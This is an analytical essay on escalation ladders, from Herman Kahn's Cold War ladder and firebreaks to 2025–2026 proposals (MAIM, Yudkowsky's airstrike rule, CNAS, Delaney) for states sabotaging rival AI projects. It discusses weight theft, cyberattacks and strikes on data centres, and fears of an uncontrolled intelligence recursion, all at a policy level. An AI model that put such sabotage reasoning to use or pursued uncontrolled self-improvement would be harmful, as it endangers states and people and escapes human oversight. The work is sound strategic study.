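# Escalation ladders for coercive measures against rival AI projects

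## Kahn's ladder: rungs, thresholds and firebreaks

An escalation ladder ranks the hostile actions open to two adversaries, from mild to extreme. Each kind of action is a rung. The American strategist Herman Kahn built the best-known ladder in 1965, for a nuclear crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union. Since 2025, strategists have drawn up similar ladders for attempts by one state (the coercing state) to slow or stop an advanced AI project in another (the target state). Their rungs run from espionage to missile strikes. One of these ladders is part of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

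Any such scheme works only if both sides can tell one rung from the next and can stop escalating. Cold War strategists spent decades studying whether nuclear powers could do this, and most of the vocabulary in the AI debate comes from them.

### What Kahn wanted a ladder for

Kahn trained as a physicist and in 1947 joined the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the US Air Force. In 1960, according to the magazine Prospect, he still wrote that leaders would probably fail to control escalation. The Cuban missile crisis suggested that they could manage a confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages. Kahn's book *On Escalation* came out three years after the crisis.

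Kahn claimed less for the ladder than its reputation suggests. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings, quotes him calling it a "convenient list of the many options" facing a strategist in a two-sided confrontation. Kahn added that many paths lead from a minor crisis to all-out war, and that a crisis need not follow any of them. He also called the ladder a scenario generator. An analyst starts with a Cold War quarrel at the bottom, picks a type of aftermath at the top, and uses the rungs to work out a story that connects them.

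Kahn also offered an arguably better image, a lift in a department store with seven floors. Each floor has options of varying intensity, all appropriate to that floor, and leaders on either side choose among them. Going up a floor is a serious decision, whereas moving between options on the same floor is fairly ordinary.

Kahn thought of escalation as a competition in risk-taking. Either side could usually win a limited conflict by trying harder, if the other did not match the effort. Fear that the opponent will react, or overreact, is therefore the main restraint on each side, more than the burden of the step itself. Echevarria (2021), in *Herman Kahn and Escalation*, judges that Kahn argued "largely in vain" for this view of escalation as bargaining with steps along the way.

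### Forty-four rungs in seven groups

In its review of the book, The Harvard Crimson (1965) counted forty-four rungs and six thresholds. A threshold is any line between rungs that at least one side considers significant to cross. Kahn put a major threshold between each group of rungs and the next. The table follows his text as reproduced in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*.

| Group | Rungs | Examples | Threshold at its foot |
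|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Unfriendly economic and diplomatic gestures; solemn declarations | None |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force; legal harassment; harassing acts of violence | Don't rock the boat |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war; "barely nuclear" war; worldwide embargo | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war; evacuation of most city dwellers | No nuclear use |
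| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Demonstration attack on the homeland; attacks on property, then on population | Central sanctuary |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Formal declaration of general war; attacks on the enemy's weapons | Central war |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | City-for-city exchanges; "spasm" war, in which a state fires everything | City targeting |

"Central" here refers to the two superpowers' own territory, and the central sanctuary is the homeland that both have so far left alone.

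Kahn placed the threshold for nuclear use between rungs 20 and 21, even though nuclear weapons first go off at rung 15. He supposed that both governments would treat the detonation at rung 15 as an accident or a limited episode, because the side responsible either had not intended it or was pretending that it hadn't. Rung 21 is the first use that is unmistakably deliberate. The threshold therefore depends on what each side believes the other intended, as well as on whether a weapon has gone off.

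Kahn distinguished three ways of escalating. A state can increase the intensity of what it is doing, with heavier weapons or new kinds of target. It can widen the area of the fighting. Or it can compound the conflict by opening a second one in a different theatre, which lets it reach a high overall level of escalation while each act stays fairly low on the ladder. The Reagan administration considered compounding in the early 1980s, suggesting that it might answer a Soviet attack on Western Europe by attacking the Soviets or their allies in places such as Cuba or the Far East. The idea failed because Moscow might have accepted losing those places in exchange for victory over NATO.

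That episode comes from *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force. It defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant, so simply doing more of the same does not count. Daniel Post of the US Naval War College, for example, told Prospect that Russia would hardly be escalating if it flew more sorties over Ukraine, but would be if it hit NATO supply dumps outside the country.

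On this definition, thresholds exist in people's minds, so an opponent cannot inspect them. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation. RAND calls this inadvertent escalation, in which the act is intentional but the actor does not realise that it crosses a line. In deliberate escalation the actor crosses the line knowingly, while accidental escalation results from a mistake such as bombing the wrong building. The case with the gravest consequences may be Korea in 1950. Chinese records now suggest that Beijing's line was the 38th parallel and that the Americans crossed it without understanding what it meant. Historians had long assumed that China entered the war because United Nations forces were nearing the Yalu river, much further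 north on the Chinese border.

### Why the order is hard to fix

Violence does not rise steadily from rung to rung on Kahn's ladder. Large conventional war, with heavy casualties on both sides, is at rung 12, while a "peaceful" worldwide embargo or blockade, which need not kill anyone, is at rung 20, just below deliberate nuclear war. Kahn ranks the embargo higher because it continues. Unlike a battle, it puts pressure on the opponent every day until one side gives way, and the opponent's urge to break out of it presumably grows.

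Economic pressure also appears near the bottom of the ladder, at rung 2, as legal but unfriendly acts that inconvenience the opponent. The same instrument can sit eighteen rungs higher depending on its scale and duration, so "sanctions" or "export controls" are hard to place on a ladder as a single item.

Kahn's rung 28 covers attacks on very costly installations such as bridges, dams and gaseous diffusion plants, the enormous factories that enriched uranium for bombs. The purpose would be to destroy property and spare people. Yet these attacks rank above local nuclear war on a foreign battlefield (rungs 21 and 23), because the target is on the enemy's home soil. Kahn had nuclear strikes in mind for this part of the ladder, so the rung number doesn't directly apply to a conventional raid on an industrial plant, but the weight he gave to location does. Clandestine sabotage fits much lower,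 among the harassing acts of violence at rung 8, in the second group from the bottom.

Kahn also thought the positions could change. He put exemplary attacks on population at rung 29, but remarked that this assumed a very stable balance of terror and that in a crisis of the mid-1960s they would probably belong much higher. By 1965, he thought, keeping nuclear forces on constant alert drew hardly any criticism in the United States, though it would have drawn heavy criticism ten years earlier. A break in diplomatic relations might signal approaching war or look frivolous. RAND asks whether the first conventional bombing of a city is more or less escalatory than the first gas attack on a military target, and concludes that the question is often hard and frequently unimportant.

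If that is right, the exact order of the rungs matters less than the few places where a climb might halt.

### What makes a firebreak

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why enemies respect some limits and not others. Two enemies who want to keep a war limited, but cannot negotiate the limits directly, need a stopping place that each expects the other to notice. Schelling called such a limit salient because it stands out from the alternatives. Numerical limits rarely stand out. There is no obvious reason to stop at ten bombs rather than eleven, or after advancing twenty miles rather than twenty-five, so a side that goes slightly over can always say that the difference is trivial.

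All-or-none limits leave less room for that argument. Schelling (2005) gives several examples in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*. As far as he knew, General Dwight Eisenhower never proposed using gas in Europe during the Second World War, even against purely military targets. The United States could send Israel billions of dollars in fuel and ammunition in wartime, but sending a single company of American infantry would have looked like greater participation. In Korea, the Americans left air bases in China alone on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids started from North Korea. Chinese pilots flying from Manchuria kept that rule intact by touching their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets.

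National territory is the most familiar line of this kind. Schelling starts *The Art of Commitment* from the point that everyone believes a state's threat to fight for its own territory, while a threat to fight for somewhere else may take a lot of work to make credible.

The word for a line that can really hold is firebreak: a threshold so clear that both sides can recognise it and keep to it without negotiation. Kahn took it from Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official, who described the line between conventional and nuclear weapons as a "recognizable, qualitative distinction" that both combatants could agree on if they wanted to. Kahn added that no other line in war was so clear, so easily defined, or so "sanctified by convention". Their two descriptions yield a test with four parts:

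- The line marks a difference in kind, so that nobody can cross it by just a little.
- Both sides can see when one of them has crossed it.
- A short definition settles which acts fall on which side.
- Custom backs it, which means that states have kept to it when they had reason not to.

Kahn also mentioned emotion, which seems to belong with custom, and the line's low position on the scale of violence, which explains why the line is worth keeping. *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 2019) gives a separate list of what makes thresholds strong. It includes agreed definitions, precedent and overt action, which gives the test some support. It also includes treaties and other mechanisms for punishing violators, which would strengthen any line, but a firebreak has to work between adversaries who have no such agreement.

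Nuclear non-use passes all four parts. Nuclear weapons remained different in kind even after engineers learned to make some smaller than the largest conventional bombs, because the norm against use still covered the small ones. President Johnson said in 1964, "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon." Violations would also be clearly visible in all but marginal cases. Some Cold War analysts worried that observers might at first mistake a very powerful conventional explosive for a small nuclear one, or that a detonation in space might not count as a clear violation.

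A rule against all nuclear use is easier to define than one that allows some use, which needs many further terms about size, target and place, each open to argument. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills mainly by radiation, relied on this point. They feared that its limited effects would tempt commanders to use it where they would otherwise have held back, and that larger weapons would follow. Arms controllers rejected "peaceful" nuclear explosions for digging canals and harbours on similar grounds.

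The role of custom is the best documented. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that a "false distinction" set atomic bombs apart from other weapons, and Eisenhower approved a policy paper that treated them as being as available as other munitions. The taboo survived nonetheless. By 1964 Johnson could invoke nineteen years in which no nation had used the bomb, and the Soviet Union later lost a long war in Afghanistan without using it. The custom did not require both sides to acknowledge it. Throughout the 1960s Moscow officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft able to deliver conventional bombs. Schelling regards that spending as, in effect, arms control.

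A line that passes the test can still erode. On one reading, Dulles wanted to use atomic bombs at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 partly to get the world used to them, so that the firebreak would be weaker when a more important occasion came. Kahn thought that the nuclear threshold would no longer be a strong barrier after two or three uses, and that uncontrolled escalation was more likely after the second or third use than after the first. Watts (2013) argues in *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo* that the firebreak has been narrowing for Russia, Pakistan, India, Iran and possibly China, citing Russian doctrine that envisages using a few very small nuclear weapons to end a conventional war.

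Not every strategist wanted a firebreak. Bernard Brodie, one of the earliest writers on nuclear strategy, thought that its advocates paid too little attention to the enemy's intentions. He argued that the Soviets knew they would be worse off at nuclear levels, and that the United States should let that knowledge deter them. A side with escalation dominance, meaning marked advantages in some region of the ladder, gives up some of that advantage when it promises to stay out of that region. The objection is fair, but it assumes that the stronger side has judged the enemy's fears correctly, and the Korean case gives reason to doubt that.

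### Deterring, compelling and striking first

States use the ladder mostly by threatening to climb it, either to deter or to compel. Deterrence aims to stop an opponent from doing something it has not yet done. It can work by threatening punishment or by convincing the opponent that the act would fail. Compellence, Schelling's term in *Arms and Influence* (1966), aims to make an opponent act, which includes making it stop something already under way.

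Compellence is generally harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, because the state has to carry it out only if the opponent crosses the line. A compelling state has to act first, continue until the opponent complies, and set a deadline. Without a deadline, as Schelling put it, "tomorrow never comes." Anne-Marie Slaughter, introducing a 2020 edition of the book, applies this to the South China Sea. She argues that American warships sailing past China's artificial islands could never have compelled Beijing to stop building them, because the patrols came with no deadline. A blockade might have compelled Beijing to stop.

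The distinction between deterrence and compellence tends to blur when people talk about rival technology programmes. Telling a rival not to start a programme is deterrence, while telling it to halt one already under way is compellence, even if the state making the demand prefers to call it deterrence because that sounds more respectable. To comply with a demand to halt, the rival must give way in public.

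Attacks can likewise be distinguished by their timing. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that the striker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack aims to stop a danger that the striker expects later, perhaps years later. Kahn described how pre-emption could start a war that neither side wanted. If both forces are vulnerable to a first strike, even a minor crisis can set off a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side considers shooting because it thinks the other is considering it. A preventive attacker acts instead because it believes its rival will be stronger later. Other governments have less reason to accept this justification, because it rests only on a forecast, whereas a pre-emptive attacker may be able to point to forces on the move. A strike on an unfinished AI project would nearly always be preventive. Official language does little to separate the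 two terms, and Kahn himself combined them when he described solemn declarations at rung 3 as "pre-emptive or preventive" escalation.

### Objections to the ladder

The most common criticism of the ladder is that real crises are less orderly. Leaders skip rungs, act on several at once, or jump from near the bottom to near the top. The historian Lawrence Freedman told Prospect that the ladder is "too neat" and can be dangerously misleading without Kahn's explanations. The criticism mostly doesn't apply to Kahn himself, who denied that crises had to follow any path, described the ladder as a simplifying metaphor, and used the word "eruption" for a sudden leap to large-scale war. It applies more to people who use his list without his caveats.

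RAND makes a better objection, which is that nobody can fall up a ladder. Climbing takes effort and purpose, whereas states often escalate by mistake, and in a war they usually find it easier to escalate than to de-escalate. The study instead compares escalation to crossing a treacherous mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom. Schelling had used a similar image in 1960, with two adversaries roped together on a curved slope that gets steeper towards the edge, neither sure where the footing gives out. Kahn did allow for accidents, at rung 15 among other places. But a ladder suggests that leaders who stop climbing will stay where they are, when they could still slide into further escalation.

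A ladder works as a bargaining device only if each side understands what the other means by a move. The historian Beatrice Heuser calls that assumption very questionable, given the Cold War record. Kevin Tebbit, a former head of Britain's Ministry of Defence, thought the flaw was having to assume that the opponent shared one's own kind of rationality. Tow (2026), in *What Kahn Got Wrong*, argues that today's rivals may not inhabit similar enough worlds to interpret each other's moves in the same way. Arms Control Wonk (2009) adds that rational choice might be scarce once somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which is just when the upper rungs would require it.

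Kahn anticipated some of this. He accepted that governments misread signals, and he drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder that differed worryingly from the American one. This is a good answer to the charge that he was naive, but it does little to solve the practical problem, because a government can know that its opponent has a different ladder without knowing what is on it.

The objection most relevant to new kinds of conflict comes from *Reconstructing the Ladder*, a prize-winning 2022 student essay by Lo, Ng and Lo. It argues that Kahn's rungs fit two superpowers in the 1960s. His list has no disinformation campaigns, and no border skirmishes, because the United States and the Soviet Union had no long land border. More seriously, he never explained how a rung appears or disappears. The essay's cases suggest that states create rungs, sometimes on purpose. India mobilised too slowly to punish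 Pakistan after gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in 2001, so it developed a doctrine of quick, limited strikes, which added a rung below full conventional war. Pakistan responded in 2011 by testing a short-range nuclear missile, apparently to put a nuclear rung low enough to make those strikes too risky.

Adversaries can also create a rung by agreement so that they have a place to stop escalating. China and India have had agreements since 1996 that limit the use of firearms along their disputed Himalayan border, where a new supply road can count as an escalation. Their soldiers have carried guns into clashes there but fought mainly with their hands, improvised weapons and sometimes stones.

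## The ladders proposed for stopping AI projects

States have made no such agreement about AI projects. The existing ladders for AI are proposals from researchers and think tanks, who disagree about which actions to include, what order to put them in and what should trigger the first one.

### What a coercing state would act against

A frontier AI project, which aims to build the most capable systems yet, needs a great many specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. It also needs code, and researchers and engineers who know how to put all this together. During a training run, the chips work together for weeks or months to set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the files containing those weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

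These parts are vulnerable in different ways. Buildings and power supplies stay where they are and take a long time to replace. An intruder can copy or delete files quickly, but the owner may have backups.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), both of the Center for AI Safety, think in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that rival AI projects are easy to disrupt. They note that a frontier project needs billions of dollars of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They also describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax, and the supply chains for the best chips as so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are less sure, because a developer can rebuild a data centre or move the training to another one, and techniques for spreading a training run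 over several sites make each building less important.

### Two fears

A state might take such action because it fears that a rival will build superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and keep control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the owner of such a system to develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and perhaps to undermine nuclear deterrence. In their example, American promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

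The other fear is that the rival will build superintelligence and lose control of it. Both dangers are greatest during an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research on their own and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then become enormous, and humans would supervise very little of the work.

A state that fears domination might be satisfied with a stolen copy of the rival's model, if it had enough chips to use it. A second copy wouldn't help a state that fears a loss of control. That state needs the work to stop, and it will have trouble persuading anyone of its motives unless it stops its own work too. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even the rival's allies would have reason to fear a recursion, since a system that nobody controlled would threaten them as well.

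### The MAIM ladder

Hendrycks wrote the original MAIM proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy*, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. It appeared in March 2025. Their ladder has five rungs:

1. Espionage: intelligence agencies find out what the rival project is doing and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage: the coercing state secretly damages the project, so that the work goes wrong without an obvious culprit.
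3. Overt cyberattack: the coercing state disrupts the project by computer and no longer tries to hide it.
4. Strikes on data centres: it destroys them with conventional weapons.
5. Wider hostilities: the conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Theft of model weights is hard to place on an escalation ladder. Spies routinely copy files, but stealing weights gives the thief the rival's product as well as information about it, so it probably belongs beside covert sabotage.

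A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, published a critique titled *Refining MAIM* (2025). It describes the ladder as a progression from small, covert and focused attacks to large, overt and broadly damaging ones. The coercing state crosses one threshold when it moves from covert action to overt cyberattack, a second when it uses weapons against a data centre, and a third when it attacks targets unrelated to AI. The first threshold looks the weakest, because the target may discover a covert operation and treat it as an open attack.

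MIRI sees two uses for such a ladder. It gives the target a chance to back down before the worst happens, and it lets a state that doesn't know which measures will work try the mild ones first to learn whether it needs stronger ones. Kahn's ladder was mainly for the first purpose, since he saw each step as a way of raising the risk to both sides. A state climbing the MAIM ladder may be moving up only because its last attempt failed. The target will find it hard to tell whether a new step is meant to pressure it into backing down or to succeed where the last one failed, and the two call for different responses.

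### Why its authors expect the threat to work

As Hendrycks and Khoja restate it, the argument for MAIM runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate all the others, or endanger them by losing control of it.
2. Rivals cannot rely on its assurances that it would do neither.
3. A recursion could turn a small lead into overwhelming superiority in a short time, so rivals cannot afford to wait and see.
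4. Governments will understand this, because their intelligence and cyber agencies already have the job of watching rival technology and preparing to disrupt it.
5. They will be able to disrupt it. Protecting a project against every kind of attack would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on research.
6. A state that expects sabotage will therefore hold back from a bid for dominance.

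MAIM's name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, however, a state sabotages a rival's project as soon as it perceives an imminent threat to its own survival, even if no one has attacked. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls this a "hyperactive" version of mutual assured destruction, with a relentless danger of pre-emptive action.

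Hendrycks and Khoja also call it pre-emption, and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. Most maiming attacks would be preventive rather than pre-emptive, because a half-trained model poses no imminent threat of attack. Once a recursion is running, it is too late to deter the rival from starting it, so a threat has to compel the rival to stop, which is harder.

MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, and critics have complained that the two were not kept separate. The forecast is that states will sabotage bids for dominance. The recommendation is that states keep their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage and add stabilising measures such as inspection, because the alternatives are worse.

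### A treaty rule and a planning exercise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had proposed something much simpler in 2023. In an article for TIME, he called for an international agreement to stop frontier AI development. If a country outside the agreement violated the ban, he wrote, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

This rule has a single rung. One advantage over MAIM is that the signatories would accept the same limit themselves, so they could not easily use it to get ahead. A ban is also closer to the all-or-none limits that Schelling thought enemies could respect. But the bombed country, by assumption, never signed. It would see a foreign attack on its territory, and the signatories' good faith towards each other might not matter much to it. As MIRI notes, the rule also assumes there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can detect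 and interrupt before it is too late.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is concerned more with timing. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the report's author is Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Its subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes takes no position on whether AGI will arrive. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists, and considers the choices facing Washington and Beijing in four phases:

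- Both states are pursuing AGI.
- One state is on the cusp of it.
- One state has AGI and the other does not.
- Both have it.

These phases can be combined with a ladder, because the same act means something different in each phase. Bombing a data centre while both states are still pursuing AGI would be plainly preventive. If the target were on the verge of AGI, the attacker could more credibly call the strike pre-emptive. If the target already had AGI, it might be able to use AGI in its response. Stokes warns, though, that the phases could blur if AGI turns out to be neither a discrete nor an observable event.

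CNAS makes nine recommendations to American policymakers. They include holding a scenario exercise on the circumstances in which Washington might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI and how it might do so, preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with Beijing about AI. CNAS also doubts the premise on which MAIM depends most, that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. It argues that a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, which might not always work.

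Newspapers and websites made the report sound more aggressive than it was. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) put the strikes in its headline. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, went further and said the report proposed strikes, when the report had treated them as a subject for study.

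In the passages quoted in the press, Stokes wants the US government to plan for strikes as one possibility, but he falls well short of recommending them. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports his view that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He adds that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions". *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, from a French trade site, quotes him calling bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The term "scenario exercise" somewhat understates this planning, which includes working out when to bomb a nuclear power.

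Even so, Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, responded to the idea by warning that if the United States attacked Chinese data centres, China would retaliate beyond the Asia-Pacific and its missiles would hit the American mainland. *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, an article from the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網, reported the exchange. Hu doesn't decide Chinese policy, but he drew the line at the homeland, where Kahn put his central sanctuary.

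### The AI rungs on Kahn's ladder

Kahn's forty-four rungs do not include espionage, which both superpowers carried on all the time. Covert sabotage of an AI project matches the clandestine acts at his rung 8. His list dates from 1965 and has no counterpart to an overt cyberattack. An attack that interrupted work for a few days would probably belong with harassment, around rung 8, but it would begin to resemble the attacks on costly installations at rung 28 if it wrecked expensive equipment on the rival's territory, though Kahn had nuclear attacks in mind there.

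A missile strike on a data centre resembles Kahn's rung 28 in target and location, though again not in weapon. Yudkowsky's rule would take the signatories straight to such a strike. The MAIM ladder places wider hostilities above this, but these could include a naval battle thousands of miles from either homeland, and Kahn put even a large conventional war at rung 12. If an attack on home soil matters as much as Kahn thought, the top two rungs of the MAIM ladder might sometimes be in the wrong order.

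Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a longer list in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He supposes that the United States leads in AI and that China wants to stop it. He lists China's options from least to most severe: cyberattacks, unattributed sabotage of data centres, frequent assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and high-altitude nuclear detonations to destroy electronics across the continental United States. He expects their likelihood to fall steeply with severity.

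Delaney based his list partly on *Superintelligence Strategy* but ordered it differently. He puts all cyberattacks at the bottom, below secret physical sabotage, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put overt cyberattacks above covert sabotage of any kind. They seem to rank acts by how open they are, and Delaney by how much physical harm they do. He also has a rung for killing people one at a time, which the five rungs of MAIM do not mention.

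### Four ways to rank the same actions

Neither list has a rung for export controls, although the United States has used them for years to keep advanced chips from China. Delaney mentions them only in an endnote, grouped with sanctions and proxy wars as pressure "not directly related to AI", which is a strange description of a ban on selling AI chips. MIRI treats export controls as the one measure already in use to stop a rival's AI progress, and wonders why states have not gone beyond them. Hendrycks and Khoja count the fragile chip supply among the weaknesses that a hostile state could exploit, but the MAIM ladder does not include blocking it.

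These writers probably see export controls as trade policy or as part of ordinary competition, but the target may not. On Kahn's ladder, a chip ban could fall anywhere between rung 2 and the embargo at rung 20.

Placing a missing rung is hard without first deciding what the ladder measures. The table compares seven actions by four standards. The entries are rough because nobody has tried most of these actions against a frontier AI project.

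| Action | Violence | Visibility | Reversibility | Delay imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | None | Public from the start | Easy to lift, but the lost time is gone | Possibly years |
| Espionage | None | Hidden | The spy cannot unlearn what he knows | None |
| Weight theft | None | Hidden until someone finds out | Effectively permanent | None, but the lead shrinks |
| Deletion of code | None | The victim soon notices, but may not know who did it | Easy with backups, very hard without | Slight with backups, long without |
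| Covert sabotage | Usually none | Hidden if it goes well | Depends on whether equipment is damaged | Uncertain |
| Overt cyberattack | Usually low | Open | Requires repairs | Probably a slowdown |
| Strike on a data centre | High | Unmistakable | Requires rebuilding, and the dead stay dead | Until the owner rebuilds or moves the work |

Export controls move the most. They are at the bottom for violence and near the top for both visibility and delay.

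Weight theft is also at the bottom for violence, and low for visibility. It is as hard to reverse as the gravest acts on the list, because a thief who returned the weights could never prove that no copy remained. Its place in the last column depends on what one counts. The victim loses no time, but a reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that theft is arguably a maiming attack, because states fear the gap between their capabilities and a rival's, and theft closes that gap as surely as sabotage would. That is right if states fear domination, but if they fear loss of control, theft makes matters worse by giving a second state the means to cause a disaster.

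Deleting code sounds more aggressive than stealing it because deletion destroys something, and it is more visible because the owner will miss the files. Yet it may do much less lasting harm. MIRI points out that developers who discover interference with a training run can restart it or return to the last good version. Deletion belongs high on the ladder only if the attacker reaches the backups too, and the attacker may not know beforehand whether that will happen. A state could therefore order a deletion without knowing whether it will be a nuisance or a catastrophe for the project, and so without knowing which rung it has chosen.

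The delay column is the one that matters to the coercing state. The target's government and public will react mainly to violence and visibility, and perhaps to permanence once they have had time to think. A coercing state will therefore be most attracted to actions that delay a project a great deal without looking like attacks. A ladder ordered by violence will tend to understate how seriously the target takes these actions.

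### Would the target give way?

Delaney reduces the argument for MAIM to three claims and gives his own probability for each:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70%.
- If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months: about 60%.
- If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war: about 60%.

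The product of these is about 25%, but it would be 39% if each figure were ten percentage points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower. Delaney describes 25% as the chance that the dynamics of MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. On his own definitions, however, the first two claims are enough to produce that delay, and their product is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States is attacked and then gives in.

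Delaney's reasons are more useful than the numbers. China may not expect to be disempowered, because nuclear forces are hard to neutralise and even a superintelligent attacker might leave dozens of warheads able to launch. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Even if China sees the danger, it may fear American retaliation or trust that it can catch up by stealing models. The United States may also think Chinese threats are bluffs, because Beijing has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. But Delaney thinks American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, so a negotiated slowdown might satisfy both governments.

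Three political scientists at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made a more basic objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. The target loses its AI programme whether it complies with the threat or defies it and is successfully attacked, so the threat gives it no reason to comply.

The objection depends on how likely sabotage is to stop the project and how much further harm the attack does. Let V be the value to the target of superintelligence, which is supposed to bring world domination. Let p be the probability that sabotage stops the project, and C any further harm from the attack. Defiance is then worth (1 − p)V − pC, and compliance is worth zero. If C is zero, defiance is better unless sabotage is certain to work. Compliance is better only if C exceeds V(1 − p)/p. If sabotage works nine times out of ten, C must exceed a ninth of V. If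 it works half the time, C must exceed V.

Much therefore depends on how reliable sabotage is, and MIRI is pessimistic. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips are spread across sites and owners, and operators who noticed an attack could limit it by turning off the power. MIRI also draws on two tabletop exercises, in which players acted as governments and companies. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both sides kept developing AI, but somewhat more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample, and players in a game face no real consequences for their mistakes. Still, the results are consistent with the calculation. If sabotage can only delay a project, the coercing state must also threaten the broader punishments at the top of the ladder.

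Hendrycks and Khoja offer a partial answer. They argue that a target that complies can keep much of its AI programme, because the threat applies to especially dangerous activities such as a recursion. This gives the target more reason to comply. They add that a state preparing to defy the threat would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. For these reasons, MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop the project.

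This depends on separating the dangerous activity from the rest, which MIRI doubts is possible. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model built to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve it after training. AI's help to researchers is likely to grow smoothly, and a state could approach full recursion in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. Schelling's point about numerical limits applies here, since no degree of automation is an obvious place to stop.

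Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems engineering their own successors without human help is a clear enough case, and that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. Courts enforce laws that depend on words like "reasonable". American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently destructive", and nobody has tested that threat by taking down the American power grid.

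The last example may also count against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy, as set out in the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason to doubt MAIM. If a vague nuclear threat deters China from cyberattacks on American power stations, it should also deter China from cyberattacks on American data centres. MAIM works only if ambiguous threats succeed against the state building superintelligence but fail when that state uses them to protect its project. Both might happen if the coercing state were much more frightened than the target, but this isn't guaranteed.

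Hendrycks and Khoja also think that if all other communication fails, a state can use early attacks to show the target that it has crossed a line. The lower rungs are badly suited to this. A target that mistakes covert sabotage for a fault learns nothing about anyone's limits. If the target is sure it was sabotaged, the operation is barely covert, and the coercing state has begun to lose the protection of secrecy.

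Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence on seven points. They argue that four are missing in the AI case: a clear red line, visible warning of the danger, reliable attribution, and a shared understanding of how the arrangement works. They are unsure whether the means of retaliation would survive a first strike, whether retaliation would succeed, and whether the technology would stay under control. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attribution and retaliation don't matter, since MAIM works by disabling the project, no matter who does it. This answers part of the comparison, but it doesn't address the missing red line or the fact that governments have never agreed to these rules.

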